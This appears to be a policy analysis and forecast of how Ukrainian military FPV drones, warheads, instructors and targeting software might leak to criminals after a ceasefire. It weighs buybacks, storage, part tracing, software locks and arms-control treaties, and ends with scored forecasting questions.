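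Officials could pay only for drones whose serial numbers match deliveries from before the ceasefire. But many drones have no serial number, and a forger could copy a valid number onto a new frame. Buying back factory-made warheads is more promising because they are harder to imitate and add much more harm than drones do if they reach the black market. Paying $50 each for 100,000 missing warheads would cost $5 million. The scheme should exclude home-made explosives, because paying for them would encourage people to make them.

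An amnesty without payment works better than a buyback for airframes, because it gives honest owners a safe way to get rid of a drone and gives nobody a reason to build one. If a buyback goes ahead, recent manufacturing dates on the parts and the same sellers returning every week would show that it was paying for new production. If it collected mostly broken frames, the price would be too low to attract anything dangerous.

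### Whether drones deserve depot space

Most FPV airframes aren't worth guarding at great expense. In the earlier calculation of added harm, 1,000 attacks with leaked drones caused 385 added deaths if the drones had military warheads, but only 35 if the attackers had to make their own explosives. The same figures can be used to compare scrapping drones with separating their warheads, assuming that scrapping half of the stock, warheads included, halves the number of attacks.

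| Policy | Added deaths |
|---|---|
| Keep complete drones together | 385 |
| Scrap half of the complete drones | about 190 |
| Separate the warheads, but attackers still get them for a third of attacks | about 150 |
| Separate the warheads, and attackers get none | 35 |

Even imperfect separation does slightly better than destroying half of the stock, and it lets the army keep all of its drones. Doing both would reduce the total to about 75. The result depends on the assumption that military warheads double the deaths per attack, an estimate that may be too high for places like Mexico.

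The main objection comes from soldiers, who may need armed drones within minutes if Russia attacks again. Brigades near the front could keep a small supply ready and count it often, while units further back store drones and payloads separately. Engineers already prepare the payload as part of a normal strike, so crews would not have to learn a new way of working.

Long-range attack drones should be individually recorded and kept in secure, guarded stores for as long as the army has them. Military guidance modules should go in the same stores, as they take up little room. Ordinary FPV airframes can be kept in a locked warehouse until a set expiry date.

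## Tracing parts, locking software and using existing treaties

Some drones and warheads will leak even from well-run stores. Police who seize one need to know where it came from to help stop the leak, and a lock might make a stolen weapon useless to its buyer. Governments wrote most of their tracing and export rules for rifles and large military hardware, and those rules fit cheap drones badly. The most promising changes are fairly small, such as putting serial numbers on factory-made warheads and guidance modules and adding them to national export lists. A new treaty would probably arrive after many of this war's leftover drones had stopped working. None of the existing rules covers open-weight models that anyone can download.

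### Why a drone is harder to trace than a rifle

Manufacturers stamp a rifle's serial number on its receiver, the central part that houses the firing mechanism and holds the other parts together. An owner can change the barrel, stock and sights, but the rifle keeps its number. Police who recover the rifle 20 years later can ask the manufacturer who bought it and follow the sales from there.

GI-TOC's *Statement of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime* (2026), delivered in August to the Arms Trade Treaty conference in Geneva, argues that a drone may have no permanent identity of this kind. Its owner can replace the frame, radio, camera, software or flight controller (the small computer that keeps it stable) one at a time. Suppose a repair shop near the front takes a wrecked drone, moves its flight controller to a new frame and puts its radio in another drone. The army's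 records still list one drone, but its parts are now in two others, and the number on the old frame identifies only the scrap left behind.

| | Rifle | FPV drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting core part | The receiver | None |
| Manufacturer | Usually one company | An assembler and several parts makers, often in different countries |
| Who can buy it legally | Licensed buyers in most countries | Almost anyone, except for the explosives |
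| How long tracing is useful | Decades | A few years, but longer for warheads |

GI-TOC compares drones with the AK-47, which governments have struggled to control even though it is easy to identify. The comparison leaves out that drones don't last long, so tracing them is a little easier because records don't have to last as long either. GI-TOC also says European prosecutors warn that criminals want drones from Ukraine. This probably refers to Maurizio de Lucia's testimony in July, so an analyst should not count it as a second source.

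### Marking parts

Officials could number a drone's most important parts instead of the whole machine. The assembler would scan the numbers on the flight controller, radio and guidance module and store them with the name of the unit that receives the drone. Suppose each of the three parts has a 50 percent chance of still being in the drone, and readable, when police seize it. The chance that at least one can be traced is:

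1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%

The real chance would be lower, because a crash that destroys one part often destroys the others. A successful attack also destroys much of the evidence, so police will mostly trace drones that failed or that they seized before anyone used them.

Marking three parts on each of 10 million drones a year would cost $15 million at 50 cents a number, or $1.50 for each $350 drone. Manufacturers would do the work and pass the cost on to the defence ministry. Front-line repair shops would have a heavier burden because they would have to record every part they swapped, and many would not bother during a war.

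Tracing should start with warheads, since they add much more harm than airframes. Ammunition makers already mark production lots, but a lot number does little to trace a warhead if the army has divided the lot among 50 brigades. If each lot held 500 warheads and went to a single unit, 600,000 warheads would need only 1,200 lot numbers.

### Keeping sales records

A serial number helps investigators trace a part only if sellers recorded who bought it. If a flight controller passes through five sellers, and each has a usable record 80 percent of the time, investigators can follow the chain in about a third of cases (0.8⁵). With two sellers, they would succeed in 64 percent. Tracing should therefore work better for military guidance modules than for hobby parts, because manufacturers usually sell the modules directly to an army or a drone maker.

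Shops would bear most of the cost of recording sales of ordinary parts, and their customers would lose some privacy. A rule that covered only large orders would spare most hobbyists, but determined buyers would find ways around it. A European rule would also miss much of the supply, because China makes many of the parts.

A more urgent problem for Ukraine is that the sales records of any manufacturers that go bankrupt after the war could disappear. The defence ministry could withhold the last payment on a contract until the company deposits a copy of its records. Ten years is probably long enough to keep records on airframes, since only about a tenth of stored drones would still work by then. Records on warheads should be kept for decades.

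### Recovering digital evidence

GI-TOC recommends that investigators combine physical evidence, digital data and live information that officers recover immediately after a seizure. It notes that the controller often holds a lot of data. The controller also stays with the pilot, so it survives an attack that destroys the drone. But police can use it only if they catch the pilot or find the launch site, and a second-hand controller may hold records of someone else's flights.

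Wreckage can help too, as it did after the Zaporizhzhia strike and in estimating how quickly Russia uses its Shaheds.

Police forces would pay for digital tracing, and most of the money would go to trained examiners. Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 drone attacks in 2025. If one examination takes 20 hours at $50 an hour, examining a drone or controller from each attack would cost about $333,000, just over 1 percent of what Colombia has spent on American anti-drone equipment. An examination may identify a supplier who is still selling.

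International police operations could cover drones with few new institutions or procedures. The EU Global Threats programme's *Tackling illicit firearms trafficking from the skies* (2026) describes a planned INTERPOL operation against gun trafficking between Europe and Asia, to which INTERPOL has invited Poland, Moldova and several Balkan countries. The plan covers firearms, but the same officers could also report drones and warheads they find. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) measures the share of seized firearms that authorities trace, but there is no comparable figure for drones, so it is hard to tell how well tracing them works. UNODC's global firearms study for 2027 will, however, examine drones, according to its *From 3D printing to drones*.

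### Expiry dates and authorization checks

Unlike tracing, which helps after a crime, a software lock could prevent one. An expiry date would disable a weapon after a set time unless an authorised user renewed it. An authorisation check would let the weapon work only for an approved person or unit. Armies have their own reason to want such locks, which could also stop an enemy from using captured weapons.

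Earlier international agreements include similar measures. The 1996 mine rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on especially harmful weapons, require anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves. No more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Export guidelines for shoulder-fired missiles, which about 40 governments agreed on in the 2000s, encourage launch controls on new designs, provided these don't make the missile less effective for its lawful user.

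That condition reflects soldiers' main objection, which is that a lock might fail in battle. American police officers and gun owners have raised the same objection to "smart guns" that fire only for an authorised user. The objection is strong while a war is going on. At July's rate of 449,000 missions a month, Ukrainian drone units fly about 5.4 million missions a year. If a lock wrongly blocked one flight in 100, it would stop 54,000 missions a year. Guarded stores might lose 6,000 to 18,000 drones in that time, so the lock would stop many more lawful flights than criminal ones. Even at one failure in 1,000, it would stop 5,400 missions, and some of those failures could get soldiers killed.

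The balance changes after a ceasefire, when combat missions mostly stop but hundreds of thousands of drones are in storage. The army could activate locks on drones when they enter a depot, but not on the small supply that front-line brigades keep ready. Soldiers would still have reason to worry that, if every drone needed approval from a central system, that system could fail during a sudden invasion. Expiry dates carry less of this risk, since nobody has to approve a drone on the day it flies.

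Locks make little sense for ordinary FPV drones, because a gang can buy a similar aircraft in a shop. They suit military guidance modules and long-range drones much better. Ukraine would build about 110,000 long-range drones a year at August's rate of 300 a day, so a $50 lock on each would cost about $5.5 million. Manufacturers would also have to pay engineers to design and maintain the locks, which small firms may find difficult. Foreign customers might object if they suspect the seller could disable their weapons.

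### What existing rules cover

The table summarises how far each set of rules covers leftover drones, their software and the weights of AI models.

| Rules | Legal force | Drones | Software | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | Binding on members | Long-range types probably, FPV drones doubtful | Not named, but members can add it to national lists | Not named, same option |
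| UN Programme of Action and tracing instrument | Political commitments | No | No | No |
| 2023 framework on ammunition | Political commitment | Warheads only | No | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Through members' national laws | Military drones and some civilian ones | Yes, unless public | Combat models probably, open-weight models no |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Through members' national laws | Long-range types | For listed drones, unless public | Combat models for listed drones possibly, open-weight models no |
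| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Only fully autonomous types | Only as part of a weapon | Only as part of a weapon |

**The Arms Trade Treaty**, in force since 2014, requires members to assess the risk of an arms export before allowing it. It covers eight categories of weapon, including combat aircraft, missiles and small arms. Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty* notes that it does not explicitly mention drones. According to Control Arms' *ATT Scope* (2026), most of the categories come from a UN register set up in 1991. The register's missile category includes remotely piloted vehicles that can carry a warhead at least 25 kilometres, so a Shahed should qualify but many FPV drones would not. GI-TOC told the treaty's members in 2025 that they were treating drones inconsistently. Bolton and Zwijnenburg, writing for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, had warned that states or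 manufacturers might argue that the treaty does not cover miniature drones and modular robots.

The gap also affects warheads. As Control Arms points out, the treaty controls explosive weapons only if they are tied to a weapon on its list. If a country decides that an FPV drone is not on the list, it may not have to control the drone's warhead either.

Members must also control parts when an export would let the recipient assemble a listed weapon. A crated kit for a long-range drone might meet that test, but a box of motors would not. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021) found that the treaty sets minimum definitions for weapons but none for parts or ammunition. Control Arms' *Parts and Components* (2026) calls the regulation of parts one of the most overlooked weaknesses in how members apply the treaty.

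The treaty also does not regulate weapons that stay inside one country, as the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains, so it would not apply if a Ukrainian soldier sold a drone to a Ukrainian gang. Russia never signed the treaty. The United States and Ukraine both signed it, but the United States never ratified it and Ukraine had not done so by 2025.

The UN Programme of Action of 2001 and the tracing instrument of 2005 are the small-arms rules that suit drones least. They define a small arm or light weapon as one that a person can carry and that uses an explosive to fire a projectile. An FPV drone that crashes into its target fires nothing, so it falls outside this definition. The tracing instrument also relies on marking a part whose loss would permanently disable the weapon, and on manufacturers keeping records for at least 30 years. Both requirements are useful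 models for warheads and guidance modules, but neither applies to drone software.

**The 2023 global framework on ammunition** covers munitions from production to disposal, including marking, storage and measures against diversion. It should apply to factory-made drone warheads, even if the drones fall outside it. The framework is voluntary, so Ukraine could start using it immediately, but nobody can compel Russia to do the same.

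Under the **Wassenaar Arrangement**, 42 governments agree on lists of arms and civilian goods with military uses, then control their export through national law. Of the existing agreements, it comes closest to covering software, because its lists include programs specially designed for military use. A combat-trained targeting model would probably count, although no entry names model weights. The controls can also cover technical assistance, including some kinds of training, so prosecutors might have a case against a drone engineer who teaches a foreign armed group.

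The lists exempt software that is already public, so open-weight models fall outside them. The United States went further in January 2025 with a national rule on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but that rule also exempted published weights. In May, before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would withdraw the rule.

**The Missile Technology Control Regime**, another group of governments, covers drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, along with some of their parts and software. This includes long-range attack drones such as the Shahed but not FPV drones, which have a much shorter range. Russia and Ukraine belong to both this regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, but China belongs to neither. Both groups decide by consensus, so Russia can block changes to either group's list.

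### What the UN talks decided

In November 2026 the CCW's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted on 29 October for a UN General Assembly committee resolution on the subject. Peru's ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

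The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording became weaker overnight. The text first lost its commitment to a protocol. Russia then rejected the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. the members had settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

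A group of government experts will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that members will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant achievement, but the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Any of the 128 members can block a decision, so a binding text by 2028 looks unlikely.

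Even a strong agreement would do little about most of the drones left over from Ukraine. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft of the agreement's possible elements, defines autonomous weapons much as the US Defense Department does. That definition leaves out hand-flown drones and probably terminal guidance too. A targeting model on a laptop would not be covered until somebody built it into a weapon.

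The draft would stop states from transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, but it has no specific rule against the theft or resale of lawful ones. Its most useful provision for limiting leakage is that states should ensure they can deactivate such weapons in time, or build in a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism. The expert group adopted a weaker report in September, so even this provision may be dropped.

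### Extending the rules or writing new ones

GI-TOC wants members of the Arms Trade Treaty to begin a structured discussion of drones. It argues that the treaty already has suitable tools, including export risk assessments, controls on brokers and measures against diversion. Members can act before that discussion finishes. *Scope of items & national control lists* (Holtom, 2025) explains that each member must keep a national control list, and the treaty encourages members to apply its rules to as many kinds of weapon as possible. A government could therefore add drone warheads, guidance modules and combat-trained models to its list this winter without anyone else's consent.

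If countries extended the rules through their own lists, the lists would differ, and a trafficker could use the country with the weakest one. Amending the treaty would give members a common standard, and three-quarters of those voting can adopt an amendment if consensus fails. But an amendment would bind only the members that accept it, and Russia isn't a member.

Supporters of a new instrument argue that the existing rules depend on identifiable objects and do not work for weapons with changeable parts and software. Article 36's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2026), endorsed by 85 organisations, urges the UN General Assembly to start a process that could develop new standards. It also calls for stronger export controls and for states to apply existing CCW rules on explosive remnants to drone munitions. Those rules already oblige Ukraine and Russia to clear or destroy abandoned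 munitions in territory they control after the fighting. Such munitions should include a crashed drone with its warhead attached.

States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That would avoid Russia's veto, but it would also leave out the countries that build the most drones. The mine treaty has itself weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine, because Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left it out of fear of Russia.

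Timing is a reason to extend the existing rules first. The mine treaty took about two and a half years from the start of the process to entry into force, and the Arms Trade Treaty took eight. If 600,000 leftover FPV drones have a three-year half-life against undefended targets, about 340,000 would still be useful after two and a half years and 95,000 after eight. A new treaty would mainly affect drones that factories have not built yet. It would be more useful if the war continued for several years, or if fully autonomous weapons became common.

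Donors can set conditions on the drones they pay for without a treaty. Future drone contracts under EU defence support could require numbered warheads, deposited sales records and locks on long-range drones in storage. These conditions could take effect with the next order, but they would not apply to Russian stocks or to drones that volunteers build.

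## Putting the estimates together into a forecast

If the Ukrainian state survives the end of the war, the earlier estimates imply that about 1,800 of its FPV drones would leave the country illegally and about 1,100 of them would still be useful two years later. The true number could easily be several times smaller or larger. If the state collapses, about 50,000 could leave. The drones would add little harm without military warheads, and a few hundred instructors could add more than the drones.

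### The formula and three cases

For hardware, one formula combines the estimates:

N(t) = S × d × x × 2^(−t/h)

S is the stock at the ceasefire, d is the share diverted, and x is the share of diverted drones that leave the country. The last term allows for ageing, where h is the service half-life and t is the time since diversion. N(t) is the number of drones abroad that would still be useful at time t.

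The estimated stock of Ukrainian FPV drones is 200,000 to 1.5 million, with a central estimate of 600,000. Guarded stores should lose 1 to 3 percent of their drones a year, and front-line units that keep no records should lose several times as much. If a quarter of the drones are with such units and 6 percent of those are lost each year, along with 2 percent of the rest, the overall loss is 3 percent a year.

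Albania offers the best evidence on the share of stolen weapons that leaves the country. Between 16,000 and 150,000 of its 550,000 looted guns, or 3 to 27 percent, reached Kosovo and Macedonia. That range may be too high for a country with working border police, though people who steal drones to sell them will look for foreign buyers. Most criminals attack people who have no jammers, so the half-life here is two to five years, the time it takes half of a batch of drones to become unreliable.

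| Case | Stock | Diverted | Share of those leaving | Half-life | Drones that leave | Still useful after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200,000 | 1% | 3% | 2 years | 60 | 30 |
| Middle | 600,000 | 3% | 10% | 3 years | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| High | 1,500,000 | 10% | 25% | 5 years | 37,500 | 28,000 |

Against a modern army, the drones have a half-life of nine months, so only about 280 of the 1,800 in the middle case would still be useful after two years.

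The low and high cases are unlikely, because all four inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. If the inputs are independent, and each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the combined range is narrower. The stock varies 7.5-fold, the diverted share 10-fold, the share leaving 8.3-fold and the ageing term 1.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale the squares of these widths add up:

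√(ln²7.5 + ln²10 + ln²8.3 + ln²1.5) ≈ 3.7

That is about a 42-fold range, or roughly 140 to 6,000 useful drones. It applies only if the state survives.

### Why the diverted share matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Useful drones abroad after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 2 to 5 years | 900 to 1,400 |
| Share leaving | 3% to 25% | 340 to 2,800 |
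| Stock | 200,000 to 1.5 million | 380 to 2,800 |
| Diverted share, if the state survives | 1% to 10% | 380 to 3,800 |
| Diverted share, including a collapse | 1% to 85% | 380 to 32,000 |

As long as the state survives, the diverted share matters only slightly more than the stock or the share leaving. But if the forecast allows for a collapse, the diverted share varies 85-fold, almost as much as the other three inputs combined. A better estimate of whether Ukraine's government and army will hold together would therefore improve the forecast more than better production figures would. If they do hold together, the most useful new evidence would be a second count of the same depots a year after the first.

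### What the formula omits

Continued production could be the forecast's largest omission. Three more months of deliveries after a ceasefire would bring the stock to 2.4 million drones. If the new drones leaked at the same rate as the old ones, the middle case would rise from 1,100 to about 4,500.

Diversion also continues for years, but the formula counts it only once. If stores and units lost 3 percent in each of two years, the middle case would roughly double to 2,200. A drone ages in an army warehouse too, so t should run from the date the army received it.

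**Reused parts** make less difference. If skilled people repaired all the drones that left, giving them a ten-year half-life, about 1,600 would still work after two years instead of 1,100.

Because failures can have a common cause, an average is misleading. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of the middle case and a 10 percent chance of a collapse in which 85 percent of the drones escape state control. The average is about 4,200 useful drones abroad, but neither outcome is close to that. An official who planned for 4,200 would overspend in the middle case and be badly underprepared for a collapse. As with software, the forecast should give a separate figure for each way the war could end.

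**Deliberate transfers by a government** don't depend on theft. Ukraine's reported shipment of 150 FPV drones to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria was larger than the total in the low case. A shipment's size can overstate its importance, though. Kempkey and colleagues note that, according to the same reporting, the Ukrainian aid played only a modest role because the group had been making its own drones since 2019.

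A new case may belong in this category. The Latvian news site nra.lv reports that on 7 December 2026 Serbian prosecutors announced charges against seven people (*"Sprāgstvielas ar lielu iznīcinošo spēku"*, 2026). They allegedly moved powerful explosives and FPV drones from Russia through Serbia to the European Union between December 2025 and October 2026. It is unclear whether the group worked for profit or for a government. Serbia had detained 11 people the year before on suspicion of stirring up racial hatred in other European countries on a foreign intelligence service's instructions. GI-TOC's exercise on how the war might end also raised the possibility that Russia would use criminals to send small packages of arms to Europe. If that happened here, estimates of theft from Ukrainian depots could not have predicted it.

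### From drones to added harm

Kempkey and colleagues use a similar multiplication in their August 2026 paper on AI and smaller wars. Their model for catastrophic terrorism is:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often groups try to attack, the success rate is the chance that an attempt works, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. They judge that skills from war zones will probably raise the success rate. They think a higher attempt rate is unlikely, because training gives people ability but not a motive. They call a rise in severity "a realistic possibility" if AI capabilities start to spread by the same routes.

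Most drone attacks by gangs are far smaller than those this model covers, but its three terms help sort the kinds of leakage. Leaked airframes mainly affect the number of attempts. Instructors and guidance software affect the success rate, and military warheads affect severity.

To estimate deaths, suppose that groups attack with a third of the drones that leave, using five per attack. The estimate should start from all the drones that leave, because groups would fly most of them well before two years had passed. The earlier figures for Mexico and for added harm give 0.35 deaths per attack, or 0.70 with a military warhead, with 90 percent of the attacks likely to happen anyway.

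| | State survives | State collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that leave | 1,800 | 51,000 |
| Attacks with them | 120 | 3,400 |
| Added deaths with home-made explosives | 4 | 120 |
| Added deaths with military warheads | 46 | 1,300 |

These figures leave out long-range drones, and attacks inside Ukraine, where most of the diverted drones would stay.

Instructors need a separate line in the forecast because they improve attacks that groups make with shop-bought drones. Suppose the 300 or so instructors expected under a peace agreement reach groups that together make 1,000 attacks a year, and raise the deaths per attack by 20 percent. That would add 70 deaths a year, or 140 over two years, three times as many as the leaked drones with warheads would cause. The 20 percent is a guess, but a 7 percent rise would still add about as many deaths as those drones.

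The forecast also needs a separate line for software, because one leaked copy can supply everyone. The earlier estimate of a 3 to 26 percent chance that a combat-trained model becomes widely available within three years implies about 2 to 18 percent within two. If a release raised deaths in those 1,000 attacks by 10 percent, it would add 35 deaths a year. With a 10 percent chance of a release, the expected addition is three or four deaths a year, but the likely outcomes are zero and 35.

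Adding the three lines could give too low a total. If leakage raised attempts by 10 percent and the success rate by 20 percent, and doubled severity, harm would be 1.1 × 1.2 × 2 = 2.64 times its old level, but adding the increases gives only 2.3 times. The lines can also overlap. An instructor and a guidance program may improve the same attack, and counting both in full would make the total too high. Kempkey and colleagues leave such interactions out of their model and warn that this could push their results in either direction.

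They also warn against false precision in the part of their paper on losing control of advanced AI, where they considered the evidence too weak for even a rough numerical model. For terrorism they use the three-part formula, but only to judge the direction of change, so a "highly likely" increase in the success rate could be 1 percent or 100 percent.

The warning applies to parts of this forecast. The share of drone specialists who will teach criminals is a guess, and multiplying it by better numbers does not make it more reliable. But an official choosing between guarding warheads and paying veterans needs some idea of how big each problem is, and a judgement about direction can't provide that. A number also lets others see which assumption they disagree with. It is reasonable to treat the hardware results as accurate to within a factor of about ten and to use the software and instructor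 estimates mainly for comparing priorities.

### When and how the war might end

A ceasefire looks some way off. Forecasters already doubted that one was near when the Kremlin's spokesman said on 7 December that no further talks with the United States and Ukraine were planned for 2026 (Xinhua, *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end*, 2026).

- In July, the forecasting platform Metaculus gave 24 November 2027 as the likeliest date for a lasting ceasefire and about a 15 percent chance of one in 2026, according to ForUA's *Шанси на швидкий мир низькі* (2026).
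- In early November, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a ceasefire by the end of 2027 at about 44 percent, as reported by Mann (2026), in *Ukraine Ceasefire Odds Fall to 44%*. The figure had dropped nine points in a day, so nobody should read much into small changes.
- Forecasters at the company Good Judgment gave a 57 percent chance that no truce would come before April 2028, according to Dialog.UA's *Американские "суперпрогнозисты" назвали дату перемирия между Украиной и Россией*.

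All three suggest roughly even odds of a ceasefire by about the start of 2028. The stock may have changed by then, and more of the drones may be fully autonomous, so the inputs will need updating.

There is less evidence about how the war will end. One set of probabilities comes from an internal memo of Sberbank, a large Russian bank. A hacker group published it in August, and The Insider's *Sberbank analysts put Russia’s chances of winning war against Ukraine at 7%* (2026) lists the memo's eight scenarios.

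| Scenario in the memo | Probability | Ending used here |
|---|---|---|
| Deal brokered by Trump that freezes the conflict | 32% | Peace agreement |
| Fighting stops without a formal agreement | 22% | Stalemate |
| War lasts another two to three years | 15% | Left out |
| Peace on Russia's terms | 12% | Peace agreement |
| Decisive Russian military advantage | 7% | Russian victory |
| Compromise peace | 5% | Peace agreement |
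| Unforeseen events | 5% | Left out |
| Peace on Ukraine's or Europe's terms | 2% | Peace agreement |

Leaving out the two scenarios without a defined ending and rounding the rest gives 65 percent for a peace agreement, 25 percent for a stalemate and 10 percent for a Russian victory. These weights are rough, because hackers can alter a document and a Russian bank's analysts may see the war differently from analysts in Kyiv or Washington.

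Peace on Russia's terms is the hardest outcome to classify. This forecast counts it as a peace agreement because the Ukrainian state could survive it, and the diverted share depends most on whether the state survives. If such a peace brought down the government and scattered the army, it would belong with a Russian victory, whose weight would rise to about 24 percent.

### Six questions with dates

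A forecast is only useful if events can prove it wrong, so each question needs a precise deadline, a threshold and a source that will settle it. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open has a question on the date of a ceasefire in Ukraine that is a good example. An armistice or ceasefire counts only if it has no end date and covers all of Ukraine, including Donbas and Crimea. A 72-hour truce or a deal that depends on a future event doesn't count.

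All the questions below except the fourth cover the 24 months after the war ends. For a peace agreement, that period starts when a ceasefire of this kind takes effect. For a stalemate, it starts after six consecutive months in which ACLED records less than half of 2026's average monthly number of battles in Ukraine. For a Russian victory, it starts when the Ukrainian government loses control of Kyiv. If a ceasefire began on 1 January 2028, for example, the answers would be due on 31 December 2029. All six questions lapse if none of these endings has happened by 31 December 2028.

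1. Will GI-TOC report at least one case of criminals smuggling an FPV drone out of Ukraine, with a serial number, lot number or court ruling to show that it came from army stocks?
2. Will Conflict Armament Research document at least 100 FPV drones from either army in the hands of non-state groups outside Ukraine and Russia?
3. Will ACLED record at least one death in the European Union from an explosive that a non-state attacker delivered by drone?
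4. Will ACLED count at least 90 non-state groups attacking with drones for the first time in the first full calendar year after the war ends?
5. Will CSIS report that anyone can download a target-recognition model that was trained on footage from the war and released without its owner's permission?
6. Will Reuters report criminal charges in any country against a former drone specialist from either army for training a criminal or armed group after the war?

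| Question | Peace agreement | Stalemate | Russian victory | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One proven smuggling case | 70% | 55% | 90% | 68% |
| 2. At least 100 drones abroad | 10% | 5% | 50% | 13% |
| 3. A death in the EU | 15% | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| 4. At least 90 new groups | 25% | 25% | 35% | 26% |
| 5. A combat model released | 10% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 6. An instructor charged | 60% | 40% | 80% | 57% |

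If Ukraine won, the peace agreement column would be the best guide.

The 70 percent chance of a smuggling case comes from the three hardware cases. If police find one in 100 of the drones that leave and trace one in ten of those, the middle case gives an average of 1.8 traced drones and an 83 percent chance of at least one. The low case gives a chance of about 6 percent and the high case nearly 100 percent. Weighting the middle case at one half and the others at a quarter each gives 68 percent. The chance is lower in a stalemate because martial law and border checks would continue, and GI-TOC also thought trafficking might be a smaller risk in that scenario than in the others.

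Finding 100 drones is much harder. In the middle case, researchers would have to document one in 18 of the drones that left. By comparison, UN experts examined only 32 Libyan missiles or launch tubes abroad after thousands had gone missing. After a Russian victory, documenting one in 500 would be enough, but many of the records needed to trace the drones would have disappeared.

Gangs in the EU can already buy what they need for a drone killing, so one could happen without a leaked drone. But Ukrainian pilots told Ginn and Goodwin that a gunman would often be cheaper. Kempkey and colleagues cite Europol figures for terrorism in 2024 that list only conventional methods: 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, 8 stabbings and 6 shootings. A drone killing is more likely after a Russian victory because military explosives would be easier to get.

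ACLED counted 58 new groups in 2025, so 90 would be a rise of more than half. The count could reach 90 even if nothing spread from Ukraine, because commercial drones are spreading anyway. The question is still a useful check on the others, because if many new groups appear but almost no leaked drones do, ordinary trade is the more likely cause.

The middle of the two-year range for the software question is 10 percent. A release might escape notice, which would lower the figure, but models recovered from surplus drones would raise it. Companies would have more work during a stalemate, so fewer would fail and lose their files.

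The last probability depends on the weakest estimate. If 300 people eventually teach, and they start as gradually as former fighters in Colombia returned to crime, about 110 would start within two years. If prosecutors charged one in 100 of them, there would be 1.1 cases on average and a 67 percent chance of at least one. The forecast is slightly lower, at 60 percent, because people who teach remotely may be harder to catch than this assumes.

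### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect Brier score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Metaculus' *Will there be a bilateral ceasefire in the Russo-Ukraine conflict before 2026?* (2024) shows a community forecast of 30 percent from 1,764 forecasters. No such ceasefire came, so the forecast scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. If one had come, the forecast would have scored 0.49.

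This score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the average score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Nobody can reduce the second part, which comes from chance. The first part is zero only when the forecaster gives the true probability, so exaggerating to sound decisive worsens the average score.

Suppose the war ends in a peace agreement and only two of the six events happen, the smuggling case and the instructor's arrest. The table compares the forecast above with two simpler ones.

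| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| The peace agreement column | 0.06 |
| 10% for everything | 0.28 |
| 90% for everything | 0.54 |

Only the column for the ending that occurs should be scored, because the others assume endings that didn't happen. Even if every probability in the peace agreement column were correct, the average score would be about 0.16, so a score of 0.06 would be partly luck. Six questions are too few to show much about a forecaster's skill, especially when one cause, such as a corrupt border service, could affect several of them. Repeating the forecast every three months and scoring each version would at least show whether the updates were improving it.

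### Early signs

Some evidence will arrive long before the questions close. Each sign in the table points to a particular estimate.

| Sign | What to change |
|---|---|
| A second count finds more than 3 percent of a depot's drones missing without an explanation | Raise the diverted share |
| Police seize sealed crates of drones or warheads from one production batch | Raise the diverted share |
| Factories keep delivering at the wartime rate three months after a ceasefire | Raise the stock |
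| Border police find empty cars with new hiding places, or learn that smugglers are paying informants at ports | Raise the share leaving |
| Grenade prices fall sharply in Sweden | Raise the estimate for leaked explosives |
| Drone companies close without handing over their files | Raise the chance of a software leak |
| A group with a poor record suddenly flies difficult attacks well | Raise the number of instructors |
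| The army moves most warheads to separate guarded stores | Lower the added harm |

Participants in GI-TOC's exercise expected traffickers to gather weapons first, then test routes with dry runs in empty cars, and start selling in earnest only when police attention faded. If few weapons turn up in the first year after the war, that is therefore weak evidence that guns are not leaking, but it is better evidence about drones, because dealers cannot store them for as long.

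An analyst can use Bayes' rule to decide how much new evidence should change the forecast. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that Ukraine is losing 10 percent of its drones instead of 3 percent. If police are four times as likely to find a sealed crate at the higher loss rate, finding one changes the odds to 4 to 4, or a 50 percent chance. A second article about the same crate is equally likely at either loss rate, so it should not change the forecast.

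Euronews' *EU sounds alarm over weapons brought back from Ukraine* (2026) describes a confidential document warning that soldiers returning from the front are bringing weapons and military gear into the EU. This supports the concern about foreign volunteers and is a reason to watch the share of weapons leaving Ukraine, but only counts of traced weapons would justify changing the estimate of that share.

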